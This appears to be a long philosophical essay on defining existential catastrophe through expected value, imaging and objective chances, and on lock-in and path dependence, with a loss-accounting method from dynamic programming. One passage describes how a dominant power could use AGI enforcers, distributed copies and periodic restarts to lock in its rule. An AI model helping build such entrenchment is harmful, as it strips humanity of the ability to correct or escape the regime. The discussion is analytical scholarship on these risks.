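Greaves describes a similar case, in which a global dictatorship will very probably last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of falling. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the takeover the expected value of the future was 60 and the best possible future was worth 100. Life under the regime is worth 0, no better than extinction. If the regime falls, the expected value of the future returns to 60.

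The takeover lowers expected value to 0.01 × 60 = 0.6, a loss of 99%. The best possible future is still worth 100, because people might overthrow the regime and then achieve it. So humanity has lost none of its potential if "potential" means the best future still possible, but 99% of it if "potential" means expected value. Greaves thinks the takeover is plainly an existential catastrophe, and that "potential" therefore has to mean expected value. In that case, it is less confusing to talk about expected value directly.

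If the regime later closes off the last chance of escape, expected value falls from 0.6 to 0. If people escape instead, it rises to 60. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count the fall as a second existential catastrophe and call the rise an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, and the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may have been others.

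The expected-value definition describes an escape better than Bostrom's does. It lets us say both that the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice to avoid, given what people knew, and that its effects turned out much less bad than they expected.

The expected value in these definitions is a forecast that allows for how people will probably behave, while the benchmark assumes that some agent follows the best policy. The forecast doesn't require specifying an agent, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose an observer at stage 1 thinks the two-bloc world is equally likely to settle early, which leads to a future worth 30, or to keep its options open, which carries a 70% chance of a split and has an expected value of 20.4. The overall expected value is then 25.2. If the world settles, expected value rises to 30, even though the best policy can now achieve only 40 instead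 of 68, and the best possible future has fallen from 100 to 40. The settlement is a modest improvement in expected value, but it destroys 60% of the world's potential as measured by the best possible future.

An expected value also needs probabilities, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord choose objective ones. A critic in an online discussion with them explained that if the probabilities reflected people's beliefs instead, learning that a comet will almost certainly hit the Earth would itself count as the catastrophe, because everyone's expectations would collapse. With objective probabilities, the discovery doesn't lower the expected value, because the comet was already on its way.

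When one of the two was asked where objective probabilities come from, he or she suggested something like an average over many hypothetical observers, and then, more simply, the probabilities of a well but not perfectly informed outsider. The second suggestion is easier to use, but it fills in the evidence blank only roughly. The outsider can't know everything, because they would then give each future a probability of 0 or 1 and we would be back to judging in hindsight.

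### A fraction of what extinction would cost

Greaves starts from the same idea and settles several things that it leaves open. One is what the "large fraction" is a fraction of. Let *C* be the event we are asking about, and let *X* be the proposition that humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

loss of expected value from *C* > α × loss of expected value from *X*

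where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but considers 50% reasonable too, and doesn't mind the vagueness because the concept itself is vague. This step fixes the scale and none of the three indices. On the scale used here extinction is worth 0, so the right-hand side is simply α times the current expected value.

The comparison only makes sense if extinction would be a loss. Suppose someone thinks humanity's future has an expected value of −10, perhaps because of what people will do to animals. Extinction would then be a gain of 10. With α at 50%, the right-hand side is −5. An event that changes nothing has a loss of 0, which is greater than −5, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves explicitly assumes that extinction would be enormously bad and says that people who disagree need another reference point. Those worried about animals, for instance, might use only the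 value of the human lives that extinction would prevent.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* has an inequality of the same form for AI agents but a different reference point. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves things worse than if nobody had deployed it, but this is hardly a catastrophe, so the definition needs a measure of degree. An agent's expected performance is catastrophic to degree η if

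performance ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal value)

The baseline is the value of what would happen without the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that is unrelated to human preferences and that a very short computer program could describe. In the building game Minecraft, this might be a map of randomly chosen blocks, or only air where a city used to be. An agent that reduces the world to this value has undone the benefits of all past and expected human work. In a toy example on a small grid, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so with η at 50%, an expected performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic.

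With this definition, we don't have to decide how bad extinction is. It still requires the baseline to be higher than the reference point, and it has no useful meaning in a world that human activity tends to make worse.

### Why news can look like a catastrophe

Greaves next asks whose probabilities to use. She starts with evidential probabilities, which are the ones an evaluator's evidence supports at a given time. This choice fixes the knowledge index, including its date. The evaluator could be whoever is speaking or, perhaps, humanity as a whole.

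So we can't define a catastrophe as an event after which the evaluator's expectations fall. Extinction wouldn't count, because it leaves no evaluator whose expectations could fall, and neither would a permanent dictatorship whose subjects reasonably kept hoping for its end. The definition would be even worse if it used people's actual beliefs instead of the beliefs their evidence supports, because a bad day that made someone gloomy about the whole future would then count as an existential catastrophe.

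The evaluator therefore has to *suppose* that the event happens and work out expected value on that supposition. The standard way of doing this is to condition on the event, which means discarding every possibility in which it doesn't happen and scaling up the rest. Writing p for the evaluator's probabilities at the chosen time, *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p(· | C)] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p(· | X)])

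where E[V, p] is the expected value of the future according to p.

Greaves's case Secret Lock-in shows the problem with this. A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it. Powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, but no one outside the inner circle knows. In the possible event *D*, the public finds convincing evidence that the regime is permanent.

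The numbers in this example are invented. On the public's evidence, there is a 20% chance that the regime is permanent. If it isn't, people will overthrow it and have a future worth 60, so expected value is 0.8 × 60 = 48. The public has a 10% chance of finding evidence that the regime is permanent if it is, and a 0.1% chance of finding equally convincing but misleading evidence if it isn't. Conditioning on *D* raises the probability that the regime is permanent to about 96% and lowers expected value to about 2.3. This 95% loss makes *D* an existential catastrophe, even though only the public's evidence has changed.

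Greaves would prefer to call *D* evidence of a catastrophe but admits that one could accept the verdict. The critic who raised the comet worried that people could then preserve expected value by not looking into existential risks, but not looking doesn't preserve any value in expectation. In the example, people have about a 2% chance of finding the bad evidence, and if they look and don't find it, expected value rises slightly, to about 49. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 48, the same as before the public looked. So the verdict is odd, but accepting it wouldn't lead anyone to waste money suppressing research.

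### Supposing that something happens without treating it as news

The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box and leave a second one, which contains a thousand dollars. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that the million is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. Some philosophers therefore evaluate acts by what they would bring about, using an operation called imaging.

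Counterfactual imaging starts with every possible world, including those where the event doesn't happen. The evaluator takes the probability of each such world and moves it to the worlds that would have resulted if the event had happened there. In symbols, the new probability of a world *w* is

p_C(w) = Σ p(w′) × (the chance, in w′, that *w* would come about if *C* happened)

where the sum runs over all worlds *w′*. If *C* already happens in a world, its probability stays where it is. Greaves then puts imaging into the definition in place of conditioning:

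E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

In Secret Lock-in, finding evidence doesn't change whether the regime is permanent. If we add the discovery to every possible world, people learn the truth in worlds where the regime is permanent and find misleading evidence in worlds where it could fall. The probability that the regime is permanent therefore remains 20%, expected value remains 48, and *D* is not a catastrophe.

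A similar case arises in the two-bloc world. Suppose both blocs have irrevocably backed plan X, which gives an expected value of 68, and then learn that plan Y was right. Conditioning on this news lowers expected value to 20, a loss of 71%. Imaging leaves it at 68, because the news doesn't affect which plan is right.

However, imaging counts a discovery's effects. If the resistance would disband after seeing the evidence, the regime would survive even in the worlds where people could have overthrown it. Expected value would fall to 0, and *D* would be an existential catastrophe. This seems right, because false despair would have deprived people of a future they could have had. Imaging is the better operation for this purpose, and Greaves also prefers it, while acknowledging that the argument isn't conclusive.

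### Old catastrophes and objective chances

Imaging doesn't help with Greaves's example of a regime that took over in 2010, because the takeover is already part of everyone's evidence by 2023. The remedy for this "problem of old catastrophes" is still to use the probabilities from before the event.

Greaves also points out that a similar problem arises in scientific reasoning. On a simple Bayesian account, evidence supports a theory if it raises the theory's probability. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's theory of general relativity explained it, so by then the oddity was already certain and couldn't raise the theory's probability. Yet it obviously supported the theory. Greaves argues that there must be some good answer to this problem, and that a similar answer should work for old catastrophes. This argument gives us reason to expect a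 solution but doesn't provide one, though stating the date is enough for most purposes.

One can avoid both Secret Lock-in and old catastrophes by using objective chances in place of anyone's evidence. An existential catastrophe then occurs between times t₁ and t₂ if

E[V, p_t₁] − E[V, p_t₂] > α × (E[V, p_t₁] − E[V, p_X at t₁])

where p_t is the chance function at time *t*. This time the change really does take place over time, and no one needs to notice it. The regime's chance of falling drops when it becomes permanent, whatever the public believes, and doesn't drop again when the public finds out. To apply the definition, we have to fix two dates. What fills the evidence blank is the state of the world at each of them, described at some level of detail.

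The difficulty is choosing which level of chances to use. Greaves suggests the chances we talk about in ordinary life, such as a fair coin's even chance of landing heads. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", and we understand what this means without settling whether physics is deterministic. The chances of fundamental physics can't be used, because if physics is deterministic, the future that actually happens has a chance of 1 at every moment. Expected value would then never change, and there could be no existential catastrophes.

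But the sciences above the level of physics, such as biology, psychology and the social sciences, may give different chances. Suppose that political scientists give a dictatorship a 30% chance of falling, based on how long such regimes usually last, while engineers who describe its surveillance system give it no chance of falling. If expected value was 60 before the takeover and a free future is worth 60, the takeover loses 70% of expected value on the first description and 100% on the second. If α is 90%, the takeover is an existential catastrophe only on the engineers' description.

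Greaves thinks that one level may be privileged, or that "existential catastrophe" may be relative to a level, but inclines towards evidential probabilities as the simpler choice. Bostrom's remarks about risk support this choice. He writes that a cave is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there, even if the cave is empty. People have to use their evidence to decide what to do about a risk, so if they don't know the relevant chances, they can't use a definition based on those chances to work out which events to worry about.

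### When failing to gain counts as a loss

Greaves also asks when an event and its opposite would be a eucatastrophe and a catastrophe. In the two-bloc world, suppose that a coming vote will commit both blocs to either the right plan, for a future worth 100, or the wrong one, worth 20. How large a change the vote makes depends on how likely each result was:

| Chance of the right plan | Expected value before the vote | Change if the right plan wins | Change if the wrong plan wins |
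|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | +317% | −17% |
| 50% | 60 | +67% | −67% |
| 95% | 96 | +4% | −79% |

If the right plan is 50% likely, anyone who makes it more likely also makes an existential catastrophe less likely and a eucatastrophe more likely, at least if a change of 50% is enough to count as either. If the right plan is 95% likely, only failure would be a dramatic change, because success is close to what people expected. If it is 5% likely, only success would be a dramatic change, because failure is close to what people expected.

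This is an advantage over comparing every future with the best one. A world that had only a 5% chance of the right plan and got the wrong one has lost little expected value, even though its future is worth only a fifth of the best. The disadvantage is that a poor outcome can seem acceptable just because little was expected. People who want to know how much better the vote could have gone still need to compare the outcome with the best future's value of 100.

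The first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, and perhaps a eucatastrophe, but Greaves notes that never settling any planet isn't naturally an event, so one might not call it a catastrophe. Something that made settlement much less likely could be a catastrophe, though.

### Many small losses and one small remainder

The fraction α also creates problems. If α is 50%, a world can lose most of its expected value without any single setback counting as an existential catastrophe. For example, a world that starts with an expected value of 60 and suffers ten setbacks in a row, each destroying 20% of what remains, ends with 60 × 0.8¹⁰ = 6.4, a loss of 89%.

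The ten setbacks could be treated as one large event, such as "the decay of the world's institutions". Supposing that this event happens gives a loss of 89%, but whether there is a catastrophe then depends on whether we group the setbacks together. The definition in terms of chances makes this choice easier to see because it applies to an interval, and a catastrophe may occur over a century without occurring in any one decade.

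Convergence Analysis argues that existential catastrophes can be gradual and needn't look catastrophic. It quotes Ord's comparison with parents who decide not to educate their child, where nobody suffers at first but the decision may lock in a terrible outcome. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) similarly distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. Someone who looks only for events above the threshold could miss an accumulative catastrophe entirely.

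Lowering the threshold makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes that people who care about the long term should work on "grand challenges", meaning events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. About 1,400 successive losses of 0.05% each would halve expected value, though none would reach even this threshold.

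The definition has the opposite problem when little expected value remains. The takeover reduces expected value from 60 to 0.6, a loss of 99%. Losing the remaining chance of escape from the dictatorship then reduces it from 0.6 to 0, a loss of 100%. Both are existential catastrophes, but the first loses 59.4 points and the second only 0.6. Someone who tried to minimize the number of existential catastrophes would put as much effort into preserving the chance of escape as into preventing the takeover, although preventing the takeover is worth 99 times as much.

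Some losses can count as existential catastrophes while others of the same size don't. If a world's expected value starts at 60 and falls by 18 points three times, it loses 30%, then 43%, then 75% of the value it had before each fall. Only the third loss passes the 50% threshold.

All of this happens because the definition measures each loss against expected value just before that loss. We could instead measure every loss against expected value at one starting date and keep a running total. The ten setbacks would then add up to 53.6 points out of 60, and closing the escape hatch would be a loss of 1%. Somebody would still have to choose the starting date, and the same considerations apply as for any other benchmark. But a planner would learn more from a total in points than from a count of catastrophes.

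### Losses that don't last

A different problem comes from Greaves's example of a sadist who creates a vast number of tortured people this century and then dies. Suppose the future would otherwise have an expected value of 60 and the torture has a value of −58. The total is then 2, a loss of 97%, so by this definition the sadist has caused an existential catastrophe, even though life after 2200 goes on as if nothing had happened.

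Greaves thinks we might want to exclude this case, because the catastrophes people actually worry about make things worse for the whole of the future. So the definition Greaves finally prefers also requires the loss of expected value to be *permanent*. As before, the loss must be a large fraction of the loss from immediate extinction, the probabilities are evidential, and counterfactual imaging determines what the event brings about.

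The word "permanent" has to be defined carefully, because it caused the difficulty with Bostrom's definition. If it meant that the loss will in fact last forever, we would have to wait to find out whether a takeover with an escape hatch qualifies. Greaves instead counts a loss as permanent if, for every later time, a large fraction of the expected value of the future from that time onwards is lost. To avoid Bostrom's difficulty, we should assess this on the evidence available when the event happens. The takeover then qualifies, because with only a 1% chance of escape, expected value is drastically lower from every later date. The sadist's crime doesn't qualify, because it leaves expected value from 2200 onwards unchanged.

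Whether to add the condition depends on what one wants to use the term for. The condition directs attention to realistic dangers, as Greaves says, but makes the definition less simple and general. It also excludes an event that is by assumption almost as bad as extinction. Anyone who could stop the sadist should try just as hard whether or not the crime counts as an existential catastrophe.

Vasco Grilo welcomed the condition in a 2024 commentary on Greaves because it may exclude human extinction from the definition of existential catastrophe. If another intelligent species evolved afterwards, the loss might not be permanent. Grilo considers extinction caused by an asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago, and assumes that the wait for a successor species would be random, with an average of 132 million years. The Earth should remain habitable for about another billion years,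 so the chance that no successor evolves in that time is e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%.

This figure implies far too much confidence. Grilo gets the average wait by doubling a single interval, the time from the last mass extinction to us. We also could only have observed a history in which intelligent life evolved. Bostrom thinks a replacement is far from certain and would be less likely if the great apes died out too. He also doubts that a new species would necessarily have the qualities we value. Partly for that reason, he counts every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe, even if some turn out to be fairly benign.

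Expected value at least lets the two of them state their disagreement as a number. If the reference point is a world in which no successor ever appears, and the chance of an equally good successor is 30%, human extinction loses 70% of expected value. That is an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, but not if it is 90%.

### Objections from practice

In the 2015 discussion, somebody asked for examples of past existential catastrophes. One reader suggested the eruption of Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, and said that only about a thousand breeding pairs of humans had survived it, though researchers dispute whether the population fell that far. Another reader doubted that the eruption had destroyed most expected value, since humanity survived. The first reader replied that expected value is always about the future. If the eruption gave humanity a high probability of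 extinction, a proportion of expected value equal to that probability was lost at the time.

The reply is correct, and it means that the definitions classify past events differently. Bostrom told the journal Global Policy that an existential catastrophe has never happened, which is right if the destruction has to be permanent. By the expected-value definition, Toba may have been a catastrophe, followed by a eucatastrophe as the survivors recovered. That depends on whether the chance of extinction was nearer 30% or 70%, which nobody knows. One participant concluded that the definition needs translating before it has any practical meaning, and that "potential" is the more useful word.

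Cotton-Barratt and Ord give two answers. First, they recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means, and they observe that the definitions usually agree, so the refinements matter only in unusual cases. Second, they point out that "potential" also relies on assumptions about probability. The second answer is better, because someone who can't say how likely recovery from Toba was also can't say how much potential survived it, unless they ignore the odds and count any chance of recovery as full potential.

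Another participant objected to the importance this definition gives to unlikely but very valuable futures. Suppose a world has a 5% chance of a future worth 100 and will otherwise get one worth 2. Its expected value is 6.9. If something rules out the better future, expected value falls to 2, a loss of 71%, even though the world already had a 95% chance of getting the future worth 2. The reply was that Bostrom has this kind of case in mind, since a small chance of settling the galaxy may account for most of the future's expected value. This position is consistent, but it means that an existential catastrophe can leave the most likely future unchanged.

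The word "value" also attracted criticism, including the question of whether proof that Christianity was a hoax would be an existential catastrophe for Christians. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that people with different values will disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. If the probabilities are objective, though, the proof itself wouldn't be a catastrophe, because the religion would already have been false before anyone proved it.

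A more general complaint is that the terms themselves influence what people think. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, points out that a civilization living happily on Earth until the Sun dies would have suffered an "existential catastrophe" by failing to spread through the universe, even though nobody noticed anything wrong. The label makes one view of population ethics sound like common sense. Arepo also argues that "unrecoverable" is an unnecessary category. If it means that recovery is improbable, then every setback, even one as small as the 2008 financial crisis, has some effect on the probability, and we might already be in an unrecoverable state without knowing it. It would be better to keep separate words for things that differ in kind, like plants and animals, rather than in degree, like mountains and hills.

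*Democratising Risk* makes the related criticism that abstract and ambiguous definitions hide moral and empirical assumptions that can distort which risks researchers prioritize and which policies they recommend.

One response is to define existential catastrophe in purely descriptive terms, and Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have seen some advantages in this. Scientists could then discuss the subject without taking a position on ethics. Greaves doubts this would help much. The only descriptive definition anyone has offered is extinction, which omits permanent dictatorships. Under any definition, people with different values will disagree either about which events are existential catastrophes or about how bad those events are. Scientists who want to avoid ethics can study particular dangers, such as AI-enabled dictatorship, and leave the general concept to others.

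Arepo's complaint about differences of degree is harder to answer, and it applies to α, which draws a line between a loss of 49% and one of 51%. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports that Bostrom himself has said the concept is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. In that case, few events will fall near the line, so it hardly matters where we draw it. Otherwise, stating the size of the loss is more informative.

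Researchers have been slow to adopt the newer definitions. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, still defines existential risk in Bostrom's words. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints instead of a single scale of damage, and gives separate probabilities to biological extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of human influence. A death toll is a poor guide to which endpoint has been reached, because a large and healthy population could be permanently powerless, while the few survivors of a disaster might still be able to rebuild. Separate probabilities are useful to readers who disagree about how bad each endpoint would be, but anyone who has to choose which endpoint to make less likely still needs a common scale to compare their values.

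## Tracking the benchmark as history closes off futures

When the two-bloc world settles its institutions, the value of its best policy falls from 68 to 40. A real civilization makes thousands of choices that might have an effect like this, though most turn out to matter little. To track the best achievable future over time, we need to know which events permanently close off futures and how to add up the value lost.

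An outcome is path dependent if it depends on which events happened earlier. Many path-dependent effects fade. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill looks for effects that don't, and sets three conditions. The effect must be one that could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently, that we should expect to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and that changes the expected value of even the very distant future.

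### "Cannot leave" and "will not leave"

People often call the extreme cases "lock-in", which suggests a state that a society can't leave. In *The Precipice*, Ord writes of key aspects of the future becoming "almost impossible to change". MacAskill thinks this leaves out some of the central cases, such as a regime whose rulers could change their views and reform it at any time, but never do.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, avoids Ord's wording for another reason. To say that nobody can change something, we have to say who has which options, and this is difficult if someone designed the people or machines in question to dislike certain changes. Their definition uses probabilities instead. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a particular time if it is notably uncertain before then, and afterwards far fewer outcomes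 have more than a trivial probability. The probabilities are roughly those of an observer who has watched millions of similar civilizations but still can't predict things like the weather.

This definition doesn't require anything to stay the same. A society could be locked into an endless cycle of booms and busts. Or suppose that either the United States or China will dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligent AI. The winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition, but which country won could still affect the distant future. The definition also has no sharp boundary, because "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree. MacAskill therefore prefers to talk about predictable path dependence, and treats lock-in as a large amount of it. The post *Here Are The Pathways* says his term may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because it is shorter.

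As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge, the definition doesn't distinguish a ruler who enforces a first guess from a thoughtful society that is unlikely to change its mind because it has already reflected for so long. It also covers both good and bad lock-in. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible values are spread, to fall by about a third this century. But variance would fall whether the world became certain to get its best future or its worst.

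So lock-in in this sense needn't lower the benchmark for everyone together, which still includes reforms that rulers could make but won't.

### Three ways to close off futures

MacAskill's first example uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Suppose one power dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It gives this system authority over all military and police AI, so that no one can build AI forces that would disobey the constitution. It stores copies in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all. Because a system that keeps learning might gradually change its goals, the enforcers regularly restart the original version and have it check the current ones. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme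 Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add details that make this more credible. Digital error correction can preserve stored information almost perfectly for millions of years. If individual systems drift at random, many copies with slightly different experiences can correct for it by voting. The three writers are less sure that every source of drift has been identified.

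The benchmark for all humans together hardly changes until the rulers hand over enforcement. After the handover, a constitution with no amendment procedure binds the rulers too, so the benchmark falls to the best future the constitution permits. An amendment procedure could prevent most of this loss. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be good to have institutions that can be changed only through a few endorsed processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

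Whoever first acquires a star system could keep it indefinitely if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, which MacAskill thinks is more likely than not, though far from certain. An attacker would have to move resources across many light years, probably in full view. The defender could keep moving its own resources at random, so the attacker would only know where they had been years before. The defender could also surround the system with dust, which would devastate anything arriving at close to the speed of light. A first allocation by "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and one by auction would favour whoever was richest. Later trade could change the distribution, but it would start from the initial one.

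In this case, the benchmark for humanity acting together need not fall, because the owners could still agree to use everything well. The benchmark for a group that received nothing falls to whatever it can achieve through trade and persuasion. MacAskill notes that fixed ownership isn't by itself lock-in, since ideas can spread without territory changing hands. His suggestions for keeping options open include delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary.

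A government can also extend a short hold on power into a long one. Suppose the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They could use that time to make it very likely that they last another 20, and use those 20 years to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders don't need to start with the technology for permanent rule, as long as they can stay in power until they get it.

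Whether such a regime lasts forever depends on how quickly the danger to it shrinks. An example with invented numbers divides the future into periods of 10, 20, 40 years and so on. If the regime has a 10% chance of falling in each period, it has a 12% chance of surviving 20 periods, or more than ten million years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance of falling instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. In general, it can last forever only if the risks, added up over all future time, come to a finite total.

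If those are the odds when the regime's subjects resist as well as they can, their chance of ever being free is 19% at the start, about 10% after the first period and about 5% after the second. They lose most of that chance within 30 years, although by then the regime will have secured only another 40 years.

### Has anything ever lasted?

Civilization has always been in flux, but MacAskill argues that this doesn't guarantee it always will be. He compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in a slot. On this view, the fall of Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years doesn't show that our own efforts will be undone too.

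The roulette wheel shows only that an unpredictable process can settle down. A better reply is to ask what has kept societies changing and whether those causes will last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss foreign intervention, ageing and death, rebellion, and new technologies as causes of change. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AI rulers need not die, and loyal AI soldiers would not join a coup. Once people had discovered every major technology, no new ones would upset the existing order.

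Historical evidence is mixed on how much the deaths of rulers contribute to change. Bryan Caplan argues that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis indicates that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. Immortal rulers alone would therefore probably not produce extreme stability, and the case for it depends on removing several causes of change at once.

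Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also point out that if a society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years. This is a good argument that a society will eventually settle if stable states exist, but it gives little reason to expect this soon.

MacAskill also doubts that the past was quite as fluid as the objection assumes. Early inventions made every later generation richer, and extinct species have stayed extinct.

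These replies make lasting effects plausible without showing that they are likely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly argue that very stable institutions are feasible, and leave open whether anyone would build them. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years unless it met an alien civilization. In *Weak point in most important century lock in*, Holden Karnofsky names a similar claim about stability as one of the weakest points in the argument of his "most important century" essays.

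The benchmark depends only on whether anything the people of the two-bloc world could do would restore the options they had at stage 1. They could rewrite their constitution every decade and still never regain those options.

### Adding up the losses

We can divide a shortfall among the choices that produced it using a result from dynamic programming, the mathematics of making decisions in sequence. The total shortfall is the sum of the expected losses from each choice, where the loss from a choice is the best value available before it minus the best value available after it.

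To state this exactly, suppose there are *n* choices. Let B_t be the value of the best policy from choice *t* onward, given everything that has happened so far. Let Q_t be the value of making the choice people actually make at *t* and following the best policy from then on. If *v* is the value of the future that results,

B₁ − E[v] = E[(B₁ − Q₁) + (B₂ − Q₂) + … + (B_n − Q_n)]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen, given how people actually choose.

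The proof starts from the fact that Q_t is the average of B_{t+1} over the situations that chance events could produce after choice *t*. The loss at step *t* therefore equals B_t − B_{t+1} on average. When we add up the losses, B₂ through B_n cancel, leaving B₁ − B_{n+1}. Nothing is left to decide after the last choice, so the average of B_{n+1} is the expected value of the future.

This is a form of the performance difference lemma. Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) proved a version for computer agents that learn from rewards, in which later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Sun's *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (2021) gives the version for a fixed number of steps. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) shows that the proof works from any stage onward, so we can start the account at any date.

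In the two-bloc world, the gap between the best possible future, worth 100, and the actual one, worth 30, divides up like this:

| What happened | Best value before | Best value after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blocs had to choose without knowing which plan was right | 100 | 68 | 32 |
| B committed itself to plan Y | 68 | 52 | 16 |
| A proposed settling early, and B accepted | 52 | 40 | 12 |
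| People ran the institutions as one would expect | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Of the 70 points lost, 32 are due to ignorance, 28 to settling early and 10 to running the settlement badly. The blocs didn't choose the loss in the first row, since they had no way to find out which plan was right. We can treat it as a step at which an imaginary adviser might have told them the right plan but didn't. A historian who judged every step in hindsight would have no such row and would attribute 60 points to settling early, because the world gave up a future worth 100 for one worth 40.

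We can attribute 16 of the 28 lost points to B's commitment and 12 to A's proposal only if we count the commitment first. If the world had already settled, the settlement would account for all 28 and B's attachment to plan Y for none, because there would no longer have been a plan to choose. We can follow the order of events when one decision clearly came first, but either order is defensible when two actors decide at about the same time. Averaging the results of the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value, gives A 20 points and B 8. But the average is a convention for sharing blame, and neither bloc would have saved exactly that many points by acting differently.

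The lemma is about averages, so in a particular history we also have to allow for luck. Suppose both blocs back plan Y, and X turns out to be right. The future is worth 20, 48 points less than 68. The blocs lost 16 of those points by choosing the plan that their evidence made less likely to be right, which lowered the best they could expect from 68 to 52. They lost the other 32 through bad luck, because the plan failed. If Y had been right, they would still have lost 16 points by their choice, but good luck would have gained them 48.

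Kakade and Langford's lemma holds for any two policies, so we could measure a history against a policy other than the best one. Keeping options open with a 70% chance of a split is worth only 20.4, so settling early *gains* 9.6 points compared with that. This is useful for finding out whether a decision improved on what people would otherwise have done. But only a comparison with the best policy guarantees that no choice shows up as a gain, which could cancel out the loss from a bad choice.

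Losses come only from situations that people actually reach, so we also don't have to judge what they would have done in situations that never arose. A government might have had a terrible plan for responding to an invasion, but if the invasion never came, the plan caused no loss. If an invasion was likely, though, adopting the plan caused an expected loss, and we should include that when we assess the government's policy as a whole.

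### How forecasts and benchmarks change over time

The expected value of the future, judged on one's own evidence, changes in a different way from the value of the best policy.

Suppose the expected value is 60, and there is a 10% chance that a dictatorship will take over this century and reduce it to 0.6. The 60 already includes that risk. If the century passes without a takeover, the expected value rises to 66.6, because 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 66.6 = 60.

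Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. Lecture slides from MIT give the example of a share price: if it is a martingale, its expected value tomorrow, given everything you know today, is its value today. Notes from Imperial College London prove that anyone's best estimate of a fixed quantity is a martingale as data accumulate. Tomorrow's estimate will be an average over what is still unknown tomorrow. If we average that estimate over everything we might learn by then, we get today's estimate. So someone who expects their forecast to be lower next year should lower it now.

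A predictable decline therefore doesn't show up as a series of falls in expected value. In the earlier example of a world that suffers ten setbacks, an observer who was sure from the start that all ten were coming would have put the expected value at 6.4 then and seen no fall.

On average, the value of the best policy stays level or falls over time, because making a choice can't improve on the best choice available. A quantity that behaves this way is called a supermartingale. The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) prove this for rewards that arrive over time, and show that the value stays level on average exactly when every choice is one of the best available. If value arrives along the way, the benchmark has to include what people have already received. Otherwise it would seem to fall just because they had enjoyed part of a good future.

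This result is sometimes called the martingale optimality principle. Rieder (1976), in *On optimal policies and martingales in dynamic programming*, gave several conditions of this kind for a policy to be optimal. Hernández-Hernández, Jacka and Mijatović (2019), in *Martingale approach to control for general jump processes*, proved a version for continuous time. Their version minimizes costs instead of maximizing value, so a bad policy makes the quantity rise on average.

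If the blocs keep their options open and both back plan X, the benchmark stays at 68 until they learn whether they were right. It then has a 60% chance of rising to 100 and a 40% chance of falling to 20, which averages 68. In the settled history, by contrast, choices cause it to fall to 40 and then to 30.

An observer's forecast can show none of these losses. For the observer who was unsure at stage 1 whether the world would settle, expected value rises from 25.2 to 30 when it does. It then stays at 30, because this observer already expected people to run the institutions badly.

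By the lemma, the gap between the benchmark and the forecast at each stage equals the losses that the observer expects people's choices to cause from then on. At stage 1 the gap is 68 − 25.2 = 42.8 points. After the settlement it is 10, because much less can still be lost.

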